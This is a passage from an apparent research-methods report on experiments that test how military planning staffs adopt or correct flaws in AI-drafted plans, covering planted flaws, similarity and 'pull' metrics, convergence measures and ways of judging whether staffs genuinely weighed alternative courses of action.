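Jansson and Smith compared these students with others who had received only the instructions. This comparison matters because common features would appear in some designs even without an example. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, report that people who saw an example used its features more often in all four design problems, and that experienced designers did so too. They also note that a designer may copy a workable part deliberately to concentrate on another.

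Military staffs work in groups, and a later experiment also tested groups. In *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave three of Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students and counted the copied elements in each team's designs. Teams that had first learned about this kind of copying copied less than the comparison teams (p = 0.025). Officers who hear a lecture on anchoring before a planning experiment may also copy fewer flaws than they would in ordinary work, so the lecture should come afterwards unless the experiment is meant to measure its effect.

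### Choosing the flaws

Four kinds of flaw are useful in a planning experiment. The examples below are for the river crossing.

| Kind of flaw | Example | What proves it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | The tanks use a bridge with a 40-ton limit | The bridge data in the orders |
| Omission | No unit guards the supply road | The orders require a guard |
| Outdated assumption | The enemy reserve is where it was yesterday | A newer report in the same packet |
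| Feature made wrong later | The main force crosses at the northern ford | A report, four hours into planning, that the enemy has mined the ford |

Broken constraints are the easiest to code, but they mostly test how carefully a staff checks details. A staff could correct the error about the bridge without ever considering the southern ford. Outdated assumptions reveal more about how the staff thinks, because officers have to go back to the reports behind the draft to find them. They are also realistic, since a draft's information starts to age once the draft is finished.

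Planted omissions test whether a staff considers things the draft doesn't mention. But staffs also forget things on their own, so an omission in the final plan may have nothing to do with the draft.

Before the experiment, two officers who aren't involved in it should confirm each flaw using only the documents that staffs will receive. If they can reasonably defend it, it is a questionable choice rather than a provable error. The eastern route in the pilots' third case would probably have failed this test. Smith and colleagues had good reasons to call it poor, but no rule prohibited it, and a pilot might have accepted the risk.

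Experimenters can have a language model draft the plan 50 times, collect the errors it makes, and plant some of them in an otherwise correct draft. The 101st Airborne staff found suitable examples in its own tools' output, such as wrong travel times and inverted phase lines. Using real errors rather than invented ones makes the test more realistic and avoids flaws that only a human author would think of.

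### When a later report makes the draft wrong

A feature that becomes wrong during planning tests whether a staff reconsiders its earlier choices. The draft is sound when the staff receives it, so a careful staff may examine the northern ford and rightly keep it. Four hours later, every staff receives the report about the mines. If the final plan still crosses there, the staff failed to reconsider the ford, and poor checking at the start can't be the reason.

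People hold on to their own ideas as well as borrowed ones. In a doctoral dissertation on engineering design, Viswanathan found that the longer designers spent building models of their first ideas, the more they stuck to variations of them. This is an example of the sunk cost effect, people's reluctance to abandon something they have invested in. Staffs without a draft must therefore receive the same report at the same hour as staffs with one.

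Suppose 20 staffs receive the draft and 20 don't. Of those with the draft, 17 plan a northern crossing before the report and six still do afterwards. Of those without it, 11 plan one before the report and two still do afterwards. Having the draft therefore raised the share of staffs that end up at the mined ford from 10% to 30%, or by 20 points. But part of that difference arose because more staffs in the draft group started with a northern plan.

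Comparing only the staffs that chose the north, 6 of 17 (35%) against 2 of 11 (18%), would be unfair because the staffs weren't assigned that choice at random. The 17 probably include some that would have chosen the south without the draft, and they may differ from the 11 in other ways.

To solve this problem, the experimenter can have the commander order every staff to plan a northern crossing. A random half receive a finished draft of that plan, and the others write their own. When the report arrives, the commander tells all the staffs that they may now cross anywhere. Because every staff started with a northern plan, comparing how many in each group keep the northern crossing shows whether staffs give up a plan they were given less readily than one they wrote. This design is proposed here, and nobody seems to have tried it on military staffs.

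If the report arrives an hour before the deadline, the staff has little time to rewrite the plan and may keep the northern crossing but add mine-clearing equipment. The coding rules should count that as a response to the report if the equipment would make the crossing workable.

### Setting the difficulty

A planted flaw reveals little about how staffs treat a draft if it is so obvious that everyone removes it or so obscure that nobody could find it. The experimenter can set the difficulty by testing each flaw on officers who will not take part in the main experiment.

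In the pretest, one group reads the draft for five minutes without being warned about errors. A second group gets an hour, all the scenario documents and an instruction to look for errors. A suitable flaw is one that few people in the first group notice and nearly everyone in the second group finds. If nine of ten careful checkers find the bridge error but 60% of staffs keep it in the experiment, difficulty alone is a poor explanation. The same 60% would be weak evidence of anchoring if only three of ten checkers had found the error, because many staffs might have missed it simply because it was hard to spot.

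The pretest should use groups similar to the staffs, because several people reading a draft are more likely to find an error than one. If each officer has a 50% chance of finding the bridge error and three officers check independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

But staffs divide up their work, and perhaps only the engineer will read the part about bridges. Tests on individual officers could therefore make the flaw seem harder or easier to catch than it will be for a staff.

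It helps to plant some flaws that are easy to spot and some that are harder. If the easy ones disappear and the moderately hard ones survive, the staffs are probably reading the draft but not checking it against the documents. If even easy ones survive, the staffs may be adopting whole sections unread.

### Following each flaw to the final order

Staffs produce several documents before the final order, so an experimenter who keeps a copy of each can see where a flaw disappears. The table shows invented results for 20 staffs given a draft with three flaws and 20 given no draft.

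| Product | Tanks on the weak bridge | No guard on the supply road | Old enemy position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sketch and statement | 19 | 18 | 14 |
| Plan after the wargame | 9 | 17 | 12 |
| Final order | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Final order, staffs without a draft | 1 | 11 | 4 |

In this example, the wargame exposes the bridge error because officers have to move the tanks turn by turn. It rarely exposes the missing guard, because nobody playing the enemy attacks the supply road. In engineering, Viswanathan similarly found that building physical models could help designers avoid copying a flawed example's bad features, although the results depended on the designers' experience. If wargaming removes many planted flaws, a commander who skips it to save time loses an important check.

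The survival rate is the share of staffs whose final order still contains the flaw. It is 40% for the bridge, 75% for the missing guard and 60% for the old enemy position. But some staffs make the same mistakes without a draft, so the experimenter has to subtract their error rate:

excess survival = error rate with the flawed draft − error rate without a draft.

This gives 40% − 5% = 35 points for the bridge, 75% − 55% = 20 points for the missing guard, and 60% − 20% = 40 points for the enemy position. The missing guard survived most often but had the smallest excess, because more than half the staffs would have forgotten it anyway. In the flight-planning experiment, the pilots with the sketching version provided this kind of baseline. One of them chose the poor eastern route on his own by picking one leg at a time and never comparing the whole route with a western one.

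Measuring how many errors a flawed draft adds to those staffs would make on their own requires a comparison group with no draft. If the comparison group instead gets a correct draft that sends the tanks over a strong bridge, almost none of its staffs will make the error, and the difference will be close to the full 40 points. That difference measures only how much worse a flawed draft is than a correct one.

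One flaw can also produce others. A staff that believes the old report about the enemy reserve may put its artillery in the wrong place and send its scouts down the wrong road. Coders should trace such errors to their source and count them as one surviving flaw. They can record the knock-on errors separately, as a measure of the damage that flaw caused.

### Unnoticed, noticed but kept, or corrected

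The final order shows whether a flaw survived but not why, so coders can put each flaw into one of three categories. A flaw is unnoticed if nobody on the staff recognised it, noticed but kept if somebody recognised it but it stayed in the plan, and corrected if the staff recognised and fixed it.

Suppose the bridge error survives in eight of 20 plans. Six of those eight staffs never noticed it, and two noticed it but kept it. The other 12 staffs no longer use the bridge, but three of them changed the route to avoid a traffic jam and never saw the weight limit. Those three belong in a separate category because they removed the flaw by luck. So 11 of the 20 staffs noticed the problem (nine that removed it and two that kept it), although the flaw disappeared from 12 plans.

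Experimenters need to find out why a staff kept a flaw it had noticed. If the engineer argued that the tanks could cross one at a time, the staff examined the draft and may have had a reason that the experimenters missed. If an officer said that the model must have known something, trust in the model is the better explanation. If the staff wrote the problem down but ran out of time to fix it, the deadline was the cause. Unnoticed flaws are the best evidence that a staff adopted part of a draft without examining it.

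Coders need a record of the staff's work to make these distinctions. Smith and colleagues asked their pilots to think aloud, but staff officers already talk while they plan, so audio recordings and saved versions of each document may be enough. An officer can still notice something and say nothing, so this report also proposes a final test. After a staff hands in its order, the experimenter returns the original draft and gives the officers 30 minutes to list any errors in it. If they quickly find the bridge error still in their own order, they had the knowledge to catch it but didn't apply it while planning.

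Officers under pressure may overlook a wrong bridge limit in any document, so an unnoticed flaw doesn't prove that they missed it because it was in a draft, or because an AI wrote it. The label test can show whether the same flaw survives more often when staffs believe a machine wrote the draft.

### Suspicion, deception and stray copies

If a draft contains ten planted flaws, officers who find two or three serious ones will probably check everything else or throw the draft away. The remaining flaws will then disappear for reasons that don't apply in ordinary work. Planting one or two flaws per draft is safer. To test more, the experimenter can give different flaws to different staffs and include some drafts with none.

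The experimenter can also measure suspicion by planting the bridge error alone in some drafts and together with an obvious error in others. If the bridge error survives less often alongside the obvious one, finding one mistake made staffs look for more. At the end, the experimenter can use a questionnaire to ask whether anyone suspected the errors were deliberate. The main analysis should still include staffs that suspected this, because careful staffs are more likely to become suspicious and leaving them out would inflate the survival rate.

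Planting flaws involves some deception, so an ethics board should review the experiment first. The experimenter can still avoid lying by telling all staffs that drafts may contain errors, that staffs are responsible for their own final plans, and that the experimenters will explain the full purpose afterwards. A sensible commander would say something similar about any AI draft. These statements may lower the survival rate a little, but telling officers that somebody has verified the draft would be worse, because it would give them a good reason not to check it.

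The debriefing should wait until the last staff has finished, or news of the flaws will reach staffs that have yet to take part. The experimenter then shows the officers every flaw and its correction, and lets them withdraw their data. It also helps to tell them how many other staffs missed the same flaws. Individual results should never reach the officers' instructors or superiors. Missing a planted flaw should not damage an officer's career, and an officer who fears a bad report will check the draft far more carefully than usual.

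The flawed plans must also stay out of real files. The safest scenario uses an invented country and units, so that nobody could carry out the plan by mistake. The experimenter should mark every page as exercise material, which reveals nothing about the flaws, and can either hand out numbered paper copies and collect them at the end or use computers with no connection to the unit's network. Shared folders are especially risky if the unit's language model searches them, because it could copy the planted errors into a draft for a real operation.

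## Measuring how close the final plan stays to the draft

Arbitrary features and planted flaws test only a few chosen points in a draft. To measure how much of the whole draft survives, an evaluator has to score how closely the final plan resembles it. A high score doesn't by itself show that the staff copied the draft. Suppose a plan scores 0.88 against the AI draft, where 1 means identical, but plans by staffs that never saw the draft score 0.85, because every staff had the same river to cross and used the same format, doctrine and abbreviations. The draft can then account for only 0.03 of the first plan's score.

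A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline showing how closely plans resemble the draft when staffs work on the same scenario without seeing it. Plans from last year's exercise would resemble the draft less simply because they concern a different river, and using them as the baseline would exaggerate the draft's influence. The evaluator also has to decide whether to compare the wording, the decisions, or the way the tasks depend on one another.

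### Comparing the wording

Jaccard overlap is the simplest measure. It divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Word overlap can score a changed plan as closer to the draft than the same plan in different words. If the draft says "The main force crosses at the northern ford", changing "northern" to "southern" moves the crossing, but the two versions still share six of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.75. Rewriting the sentence as "Most of the brigade fords the river in the north" keeps the plan the same, but the two versions share only one of 14 distinct words, an overlap of 0.07.

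Edit distance has the same weakness. It is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

Turning "northern" into "southern" takes two replacements in a sentence of 43 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/43 = 0.95.

Text embeddings cope better with paraphrase. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is

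cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of the lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8. Cosine similarity doesn't show which features of the two plans are alike.

Before relying on a measure of how much the final plan differs from the draft, evaluators can test it on texts altered in known ways. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested a measure based on embeddings of individual words this way, then used it to score how much language models' advice varied when given the same crisis repeatedly. The test used ordinary texts and a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means roughly unrelated. Replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average, reordering the text scored 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible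 scored 0.37.

Those scores are in the right order, but the 0.37 came from changing the meaning of an entire text. Moving the main crossing changes only a few words in a plan of several pages, so the score might barely change. An evaluator can check this by making two altered copies of the draft, one that rewords every sentence but keeps every decision, and one that moves the crossing but keeps the rest of the wording. If the reworded copy scores as less similar to the draft than the copy with the new crossing, the measure mostly tracks style.

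### Comparing the decisions

Coders can instead reduce each plan to a table of decisions and calculate the share that match. The software in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple table that lists which of 14 locations each platoon in a Swedish battalion goes to. If two plans for ten platoons agree on where seven of them go, the share of matching decisions is 0.7.

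Some AI drafts are nearly in this form already. The template in *COA-GPT* (2024) requires an overview of each course of action and a command for every friendly unit. A person usually has to code the staff's plan. Besides locations, the table should include the main effort, the task organization (which units work under which headquarters), the phases, the timings and the routes.

The shortened table below codes the river crossing, where the staff kept the draft's central idea and reworked the details.

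| Decision | Weight | Draft | Final plan | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main crossing | 3 | Northern ford | Northern ford | Yes |
| Feint | 2 | Southern ford | Southern ford | Yes |
| Position of the reserve | 2 | Behind the hill | Behind the hill | Yes |
| Hour the reserve goes in | 1 | H+6 | H+8 | No |
| Position of the artillery | 1 | Orchard | Quarry | No |
| Supply route | 1 | Valley road | Ridge road | No |

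Three of the six decisions match, a share of 0.50. But this counts the supply route as heavily as the crossing. With weights, the similarity is

S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of decision i, and mᵢ is 1 if that decision matches and 0 if it doesn't. Here S = (3 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.70. Officers who have seen neither the draft nor the plans should set the weights in advance, for example by judging how much else would have to change if a particular decision did.

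Weights matter because a plan has far more details than central ideas. A synchronization matrix reproduced by Kott and colleagues has entries as small as diverting two drones to watch one decision point. If coders counted every entry equally, a staff could change dozens of details, keep the draft's northern crossing and still look independent of the draft.

Decisions should count more than wording because soldiers carry out the decisions and the enemy responds to them. Wording still helps show where part of a plan came from. Two staffs may choose the northern ford independently, but they are unlikely to write the same unusual ten-word phrase by accident. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* uses this idea in its adoption score, which is the share of word sequences in the final text that first appeared in the AI's output, excluding any the writer had typed into the prompt.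 In a planning experiment, the evaluator should also exclude sequences that appear in the orders or in doctrine.

### Comparing how tasks depend on one another

A decision table may miss a change in how the tasks support one another. Suppose the draft and the final plan contain the same four tasks: artillery fires on the far bank, engineers clear the ford, tanks cross, and infantry secure the far bank. In the draft, the artillery protects the engineers, the cleared ford lets the tanks cross, and the tanks cover the infantry. In the final plan, the artillery protects the infantry, who cross first in boats. The infantry then cover the engineers, who clear the ford for the tanks.

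The Jaccard overlap of the tasks is 1. But each plan has three links in which one task makes another possible, and only the link from the engineers to the tanks appears in both. Together the plans contain five different links, so the overlap of the links is 1/5, or 0.2.

Researchers in automated planning, who write software that works out sequences of actions, call these causal links. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) defines the distance between two plans as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their actions or of their causal links. It also defines a distance based on the situation after each step. In its worked example, two plans with no actions in common have a distance of 1 by actions but only 0.72 by situation. Two staffs might likewise clear the far bank by different means but hold the same ground at every hour. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*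 (2016) uses all three distances to compare a plan with an expected one, which is close to comparing a final plan with a draft.

Measures based on actions can mislead in both directions, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, show with plans for moving crates. Two of their 15-step plans were the same except that they used different trucks. Nine steps in each plan named the truck, so only six steps matched, and the overlap was

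6 / (6 + 9 + 9) = 0.25.

Two other plans had the same steps but placed the crates in a different order, and their overlap was 1. Coders of military plans can avoid the truck problem by writing "a tank company" instead of "B Company" wherever the companies are interchangeable. They should also record the order of the main tasks. A weighted decision table is probably the best main measure for most experiments, because officers can read it and dispute its entries. Coding the links is worth the extra work if staffs often keep a draft's tasks but rearrange them.

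### From similarity to pull

So far, pull has been a simple difference between averages, such as 0.70 with the draft and 0.50 without it. That difference of 0.20 would mean more if the baseline were 0.75, because the score could then rise by at most 0.25. Dividing by the room available turns pull into a proportion:

pull = (similarity with the draft seen − baseline similarity) / (1 − baseline similarity).

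With a baseline of 0.50, pull is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. On average, seeing the draft moved plans 40% of the way from what staffs would have written anyway to an exact copy of the draft. A negative pull means staffs steered away from the draft. Kappa, which measures agreement between judges, has the same form, with chance agreement in place of the baseline.

Pull becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to 1. The plan that scored 0.88 against a baseline of 0.85 has a pull of 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.20. If the true baseline were 0.87, its pull would be only 0.08, and if it were 0.83, 0.29. The evaluator should therefore calculate pull from group averages and report a confidence interval, for example by repeatedly resampling whole staffs. Dropping decisions that nearly every pilot staff makes in the same way without a draft, such as keeping a reserve, also helps, because the draft has almost no room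 to influence them.

### A baseline for 47 writers

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used this kind of baseline for short texts. Their 47 participants read a story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks, judging a character's decision and rewriting the final scene from another character's point of view. Each participant had an AI suggestion for only one of the tasks. The researchers compared every response with the AI suggestion for its task, even when the writer had never seen that suggestion.

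| Measure | Suggestion not seen | Suggestion seen | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Matching sentiment on aspects of the story | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The embedding scores show how misleading a raw score can be. People who saw the suggestion scored 0.676, but people who had never seen it scored 95% as much. For embeddings, the pull is

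(0.676 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) = 0.034 / 0.358 ≈ 0.09,

and for word overlap it is

(0.108 − 0.093) / (1 − 0.093) = 0.015 / 0.907 ≈ 0.02.

The pull is more than five times as large when measured with embeddings as with word overlap, yet word overlap has the lower p-value. Relative to how much the differences varied between participants, the two effects were about the same size (0.26 for embeddings and 0.29 for word overlap), so the evidence for each is about equally strong.

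The difference in pull probably has more to do with the scales. The formula treats 1 as the score of a text that follows the suggestion completely. But a word overlap of 1 requires exactly the same vocabulary as the suggestion, and even a close paraphrase scores far lower. Dividing by 0.907 therefore makes the pull look tiny.

To set a more realistic ceiling, a planning experiment could have several officers rewrite the draft in their own words while keeping every decision, then replace the 1 in the formula with the average score of their versions. If paraphrases of Welzel and Vincent's suggestions had an average word overlap of 0.25 (an invented figure), the pull would be 0.015 / (0.25 − 0.093), or about 0.10. The ceiling for embeddings would also fall below 1, which would raise the pull measured with embeddings. Without such a ceiling, it is safer not to compare the size of pulls from different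 measures.

Most of the influence appeared in the character-judging task, where the suggestion was a complete answer. Word overlap rose from 0.104 to 0.128 in that task, but only from 0.082 to 0.087 in the rewriting task, where the suggestion was an outline. Because the tasks also differed, we can't conclude from the experiment that outlines influence people less than full answers. Of the 37 participants who said they used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned its wording.

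Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory. They use "adoption" to mean resemblance to the suggestion and reserve "overreliance" for adoption that does harm. This is similar to the distinction between pull and anchoring.

### Wording can fade while ideas remain

Writers in that experiment could read the suggestion but did not start from it. A staff that edits a draft is more like the writers in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In its two experiments, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches for a digital camera. Random assignment determined who could use an AI assistant and whether the promised bonus depended on originality or on technical quality. Most people with the assistant asked it for at least one full draft.

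The experiments measured how much the texts within each group resembled one another, not how strongly any particular draft pulled them towards it. They also show what happened to the AI's influence between the first draft and the submitted text. The table gives results for people rewarded for quality. Each figure shows how much more their texts resembled one another than texts written without AI did.

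| Texts and measure | First AI drafts | Submitted texts | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, shared wording | 0.022 | 0.001 | 3% |
| Stories, embeddings | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Pitches, shared wording | 0.114 | 0.052 | 46% |
| Pitches, embeddings | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |

Editing removed almost all the extra similarity in the stories' wording, but about a third of it remained in the embeddings. This wasn't true of every embedding model. Across seven models and two kinds of reward, the submitted stories were still clearly more alike in nine of 14 comparisons. Embeddings also pick up style, so the remaining similarity reflects style as well as ideas. In the pitches, the similarity in wording persisted too, perhaps because people had at most 125 words and a fixed list of features to describe.

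If a staff edited its draft in this way, a measure of wording would show almost no pull. A draft's influence also depends on people's goals. For the pitches, the share remaining in the embeddings was 68% among people rewarded for quality and 19% among those rewarded for originality. So the pull an evaluator measures in an exercise may not apply to staffs with different orders or incentives.

### What revision logs add

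A revision log is a timed record of the changes that turned a draft into the final version. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, collected such logs from 297 people who edited abstracts of computer science papers and could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted the edited versions. Some people received the original human-written abstract, and others received one that a language model had written about the same paper.

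When the experimenters did not reveal the source, the average edit distance was 310 characters for human abstracts and 245 for AI ones. By this measure, the editors stayed closer to the AI drafts. But they also found the AI abstracts easier to read, and reviewers accepted the edited versions about equally often (73% for human abstracts and 71% for AI ones), so the AI drafts may have needed less work. Editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones, so the amount of editing also depends on who does it.

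In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 of these logs, which contain about 270 edits each. Before editing, the AI abstracts had better-structured sentences than the human ones and made it clearer who did what, but they were less coherent as a whole. These differences remained after editing. Because each person was randomly assigned a version to edit, the starting drafts must have caused most of the remaining differences. This doesn't prove anchoring, because the two versions differed in quality and an editor has good reason to keep a clear sentence.

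The logs also show what kinds of changes people made. Da Silva and colleagues grouped the edits into bursts, separated by pauses of more than two seconds or by a jump to another part of the text. Among editors with at least a master's degree, learning that an abstract came from AI reduced the share of bursts that restructured the text by 16 percentage points and raised the share that only replaced words or phrases by 19 points. A staff that distrusts an AI draft might similarly reword it heavily but leave its structure alone. The edit distance would then grow even though the plan stayed just as close to the draft's main idea.

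Hazra and colleagues found that Google Docs and Microsoft Word save versions too rarely to capture every edit, so they built an editor that recorded each keystroke. A planning experiment needs less detail. Saving every document and map overlay every ten minutes would usually show when each entry in the decision table changed, and the evaluator could then plot similarity to the draft over the day. In the story experiment, texts written with AI grew steadily less alike during the session, and texts by writers rewarded for originality began to diverge from those by writers rewarded for quality after about 12 minutes. A similar graph for staffs would show whether they move away from the draft early or only after the wargame.

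Logs can reveal work that doesn't appear in the final plan. One staff might never touch the draft's northern crossing, while another moves it south and then back two hours later. Both final plans match the draft, but the second staff clearly worked on an alternative. The first staff may have discussed one at the map, so an unchanged entry doesn't prove that nobody questioned it.

### Comparing a plan with the draft its staff did not see

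Paired drafts of equal merit provide a stronger baseline. If half the staffs receive a northern draft and half a southern one, the evaluator can score every plan against both drafts and calculate

gap = similarity to the draft seen − similarity to the draft not seen.

Here are some invented averages:

| Staffs | Similarity to northern draft | Similarity to southern draft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
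| Given the northern draft | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Given the southern draft | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

The average gap is 0.08. Shared doctrine, format and facts raise both scores by about the same amount, so they cancel out in the gap. A general preference for the north cancels out when the two groups are averaged. If the drafts had no influence, both groups would have the same scores, say 0.67 for similarity to the northern draft and 0.63 for the southern one. The gap would then be 0.04 for staffs given the northern draft and −0.04 for staffs given the southern one, and the average would be zero.

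The evaluator can also express the gap as a proportion of the gap that an exact copy of one draft would have. If the two drafts score 0.80 against each other, an exact copy would have a gap of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, so the observed gap of 0.08 is 40% of that.

Each gap is the difference between two scores for the same plan, so a staff's habit of writing very long or very short plans has little effect on the result. As with any paired drafts, the merit of the drafts can't explain an average gap above zero.

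But the gap doesn't measure influence from anything the two drafts share. If both put the reserve behind the same hill and every staff copies that, the gap stays the same. Detecting that influence still requires staffs with no draft. Paired drafts also differ in only a few words, so the evaluator should calculate the gap from the decision table, where those differences count for more.

### Whether staffs' plans become more alike

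Pull measures how close plans stay to a draft. A commander may also want to know whether the plans have become more like one another, and so more predictable. For n staffs with plans P₁ to Pₙ, convergence is the average similarity over all pairs:

C = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ S(Pᵢ, Pⱼ), summed over every pair with i < j.

Suppose again that 11 of the 20 staffs without the draft cross in the north and nine in the south, while all 20 staffs with the draft cross in the north. If the similarity of two plans is 1 when they use the same ford and 0 otherwise, C is 91/190, or 0.48, without the draft and 1 with it.

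Convergence between staffs' plans and pull toward the draft can each occur without the other. If every staff corrects the same fault in the draft in the same way, their plans become more alike while moving away from the draft. When each staff closely follows a different draft, pull is high, but the plans may be no more alike than they would have been without drafts.

It therefore matters whether staffs share one draft or generate their own. Shrivastava and colleagues asked five language models, all released by mid-2024, for advice on the same crisis 20 times per simulation, and the recommendations differed substantially in meaning. The AI's first drafts in the story experiment, by contrast, were strikingly similar. If staffs in real operations will each prompt a model themselves, the experimenter should give every staff a separately generated draft. The evaluator can then calculate the share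 of the drafts' extra similarity that survives:

(C with drafts − C without drafts) / (similarity among the drafts − C without drafts).

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* uses this ratio to calculate the shares remaining in its stories and pitches. If every staff receives the same printed draft, the similarity among the drafts is 1, and the ratio has the same form as pull.

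Twenty staffs form 190 pairs but are only 20 independent observations. One unusual staff appears in 19 pairs and can noticeably lower the average. The writing experiments used a jackknife to account for this, which means leaving out one participant at a time, recalculating the average, and using the variation between the results to estimate the average's uncertainty. An evaluator can do the same by leaving out one whole staff at a time.

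An average over pairs can also hide how many different plans there are. Suppose two of four staffs submit one plan and the other two submit a completely different one. Four of the six pairs are at a distance of 1 and two are at 0, so the average distance is 0.67. If the four staffs instead submit four different plans, each 0.6 from the others, the average is 0.6. The second group scores as less varied, even though an enemy would have to prepare for four plans instead of two. The smallest distance between any pair, which *Planning with Partial Preference Models* also uses, reveals the duplicates because it is 0 in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

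*Behaviour Planning* (2024) proposes counting the distinct behaviours in a set of plans instead of adding up distances. The count depends on which features make two plans distinct. For example, two plans that cross in the north at different hours count as one behaviour if only where they cross matters, but as two if the hour matters too. The evaluator should choose those features before reading any of the plans.

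## Counting the alternatives a staff genuinely considered

Similarity scores can't show whether a staff worked through other courses of action before keeping the draft's plan. An evaluator therefore also has to find out which alternatives the staff considered and how seriously. It is easiest to count the courses of action that the staff briefed to its commander, but that number mostly shows whether the staff followed the rules.

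### Why the number of briefed options is a poor measure

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) requires each course of action to pass a test of "exclusivity". Each option must differ enough from the others to make its comparative advantages and disadvantages clear. The staff should fix or drop any option that fails rather than show it to the commander.

A staff can pass this test with an option that nobody means to choose. Crossing the river by helicopter is different from fording it, even if the staff included the helicopter option only because the commander was sure to reject it. Officers call this a throwaway course of action. *A Lesson from History* (Chersicla, 2023) gives three reasons for presenting one: the planner wants to steer the commander towards another option, the planner thinks the commander's preference is already obvious, or the staff has run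 out of time. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) reports, from experience of teaching Army planning, that staffs habitually produce the option they were directed to produce "with two throwaways".

Both are experienced officers describing what they have seen, and neither offers a count. Some planners don't produce even token alternatives. The U.S. Army's *Developing multiple sustainment courses of action in support of a maneuver plan*, written by an observer-trainer, reports that planners responsible for supply and support too often presented a single option.

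None of Chersicla's reasons involves AI, so a staff that briefs the AI draft and two throwaways may be doing what it would have done with its own first idea. If staffs without a draft also brief one serious option and two throwaways, both groups score three, and the score would still be three if the draft had displaced a serious alternative. Language models also make throwaways easier to produce, since a model can write a presentable one in a minute.

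The commander's choice doesn't show which options were serious either. Chersicla tells the story of Nicias, an Athenian general who opposed an expedition to Sicily in 415 BC and tried to put voters off by exaggerating the forces it would need, but they approved the larger expedition.

The commander's instructions also affect the count. Under the U.S. Army's staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), the commander can set the number and type of options and limit them when time is short. In an experiment, whoever plays the commander should give every staff the same instructions and express no preference. Asking for exactly three options would leave almost no variation in the count, so it is better to ask for as many as the staff thinks worth developing.

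### Four signs of genuine consideration

Observers can't see what officers are thinking, but they can look for things officers do when they take an option seriously. The four signs below are a proposal, based largely on what doctrine already asks staffs to do.

| Sign | Example for the southern crossing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The staff developed it in comparable detail | It has its own timings, artillery positions and supply route | A language model can fill in the details in seconds |
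| The staff tested it against the enemy's likely moves | An officer playing the enemy sends the reserve to the southern ford | The staff may have chosen an unlikely enemy move |
| Someone argued for it | The engineer says the southern banks are firmer | A superior may have told the engineer to speak up for it |
| The staff rejected it for a stated reason | The enemy reserve would get there 40 minutes before the brigade | The staff may have built in the flaw from the start |

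The second sign is the hardest to fake, because somebody has to work out what the enemy would do. NATO recommends wargaming each course of action against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action. Marine Corps University's *5-30 COA WG Tips* suggests using enemy courses of action that the intelligence section has developed and the staff has approved. A coder can therefore check whether the staff tested the southern crossing against the same enemy moves as the northern one. If the staff wargamed the northern plan for four turns against a strong enemy and the southern plan for one turn against a weak one, it probably included the southern plan only for show.

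The same tips include analysing each option independently during the wargame, without comparing it to the others. Staffs may therefore argue for one option over another only after the wargame, and a coder who stops listening when it ends would miss those arguments.

Reasons for rejection need to be specific to the plan, like the 40-minute delay, because "too risky" could apply to any plan. It also helps to note whether anyone tried to fix the problem. A staff that looks for a faster southern route before giving up has taken the option more seriously than one that accepts the first objection. Brender points out that rejected options can become backup or deception plans because they could have worked, so a staff that keeps the southern crossing as its backup presumably thinks it workable.

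The decision matrix, a table in which staffs rank their options on several criteria, is weaker evidence. A U.S. Army planning manual, amended in 2016 and since replaced, includes a sample matrix in which the second option wins by 10 points to 11 (lower is better). Raising the weight of one criterion, civil control, from 1 to 3 makes the first option win by 13 to 14. A staff that has already decided can easily find weights that favor its choice, and the manual warns that these judgements are highly subjective.

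The experimenter also has to decide how many signs are enough. One reasonable rule is to count an alternative as seriously considered if it shows at least three of the four. For the option the staff chose, a stated reason for choosing it replaces the reason for rejection. Also reporting the results with two and four signs required would show how much they depend on the rule.

Staffs are sometimes right to drop an option early. If the intelligence officer reports that the enemy has mined the southern ford, the staff doesn't need to develop a southern plan in detail. That option will show only one or two signs of genuine consideration, even though the staff handled it properly. Coders can list such options separately as screened out, as long as someone gave a reason that, if true, would have ruled the option out.

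### Different classes of solution and variants of one

A staff that compares a northern crossing at dawn, the same crossing at midnight and the same crossing with a larger reserve has considered only one idea, even if all three options show every sign of serious consideration. Coders should therefore sort options into classes before counting them.

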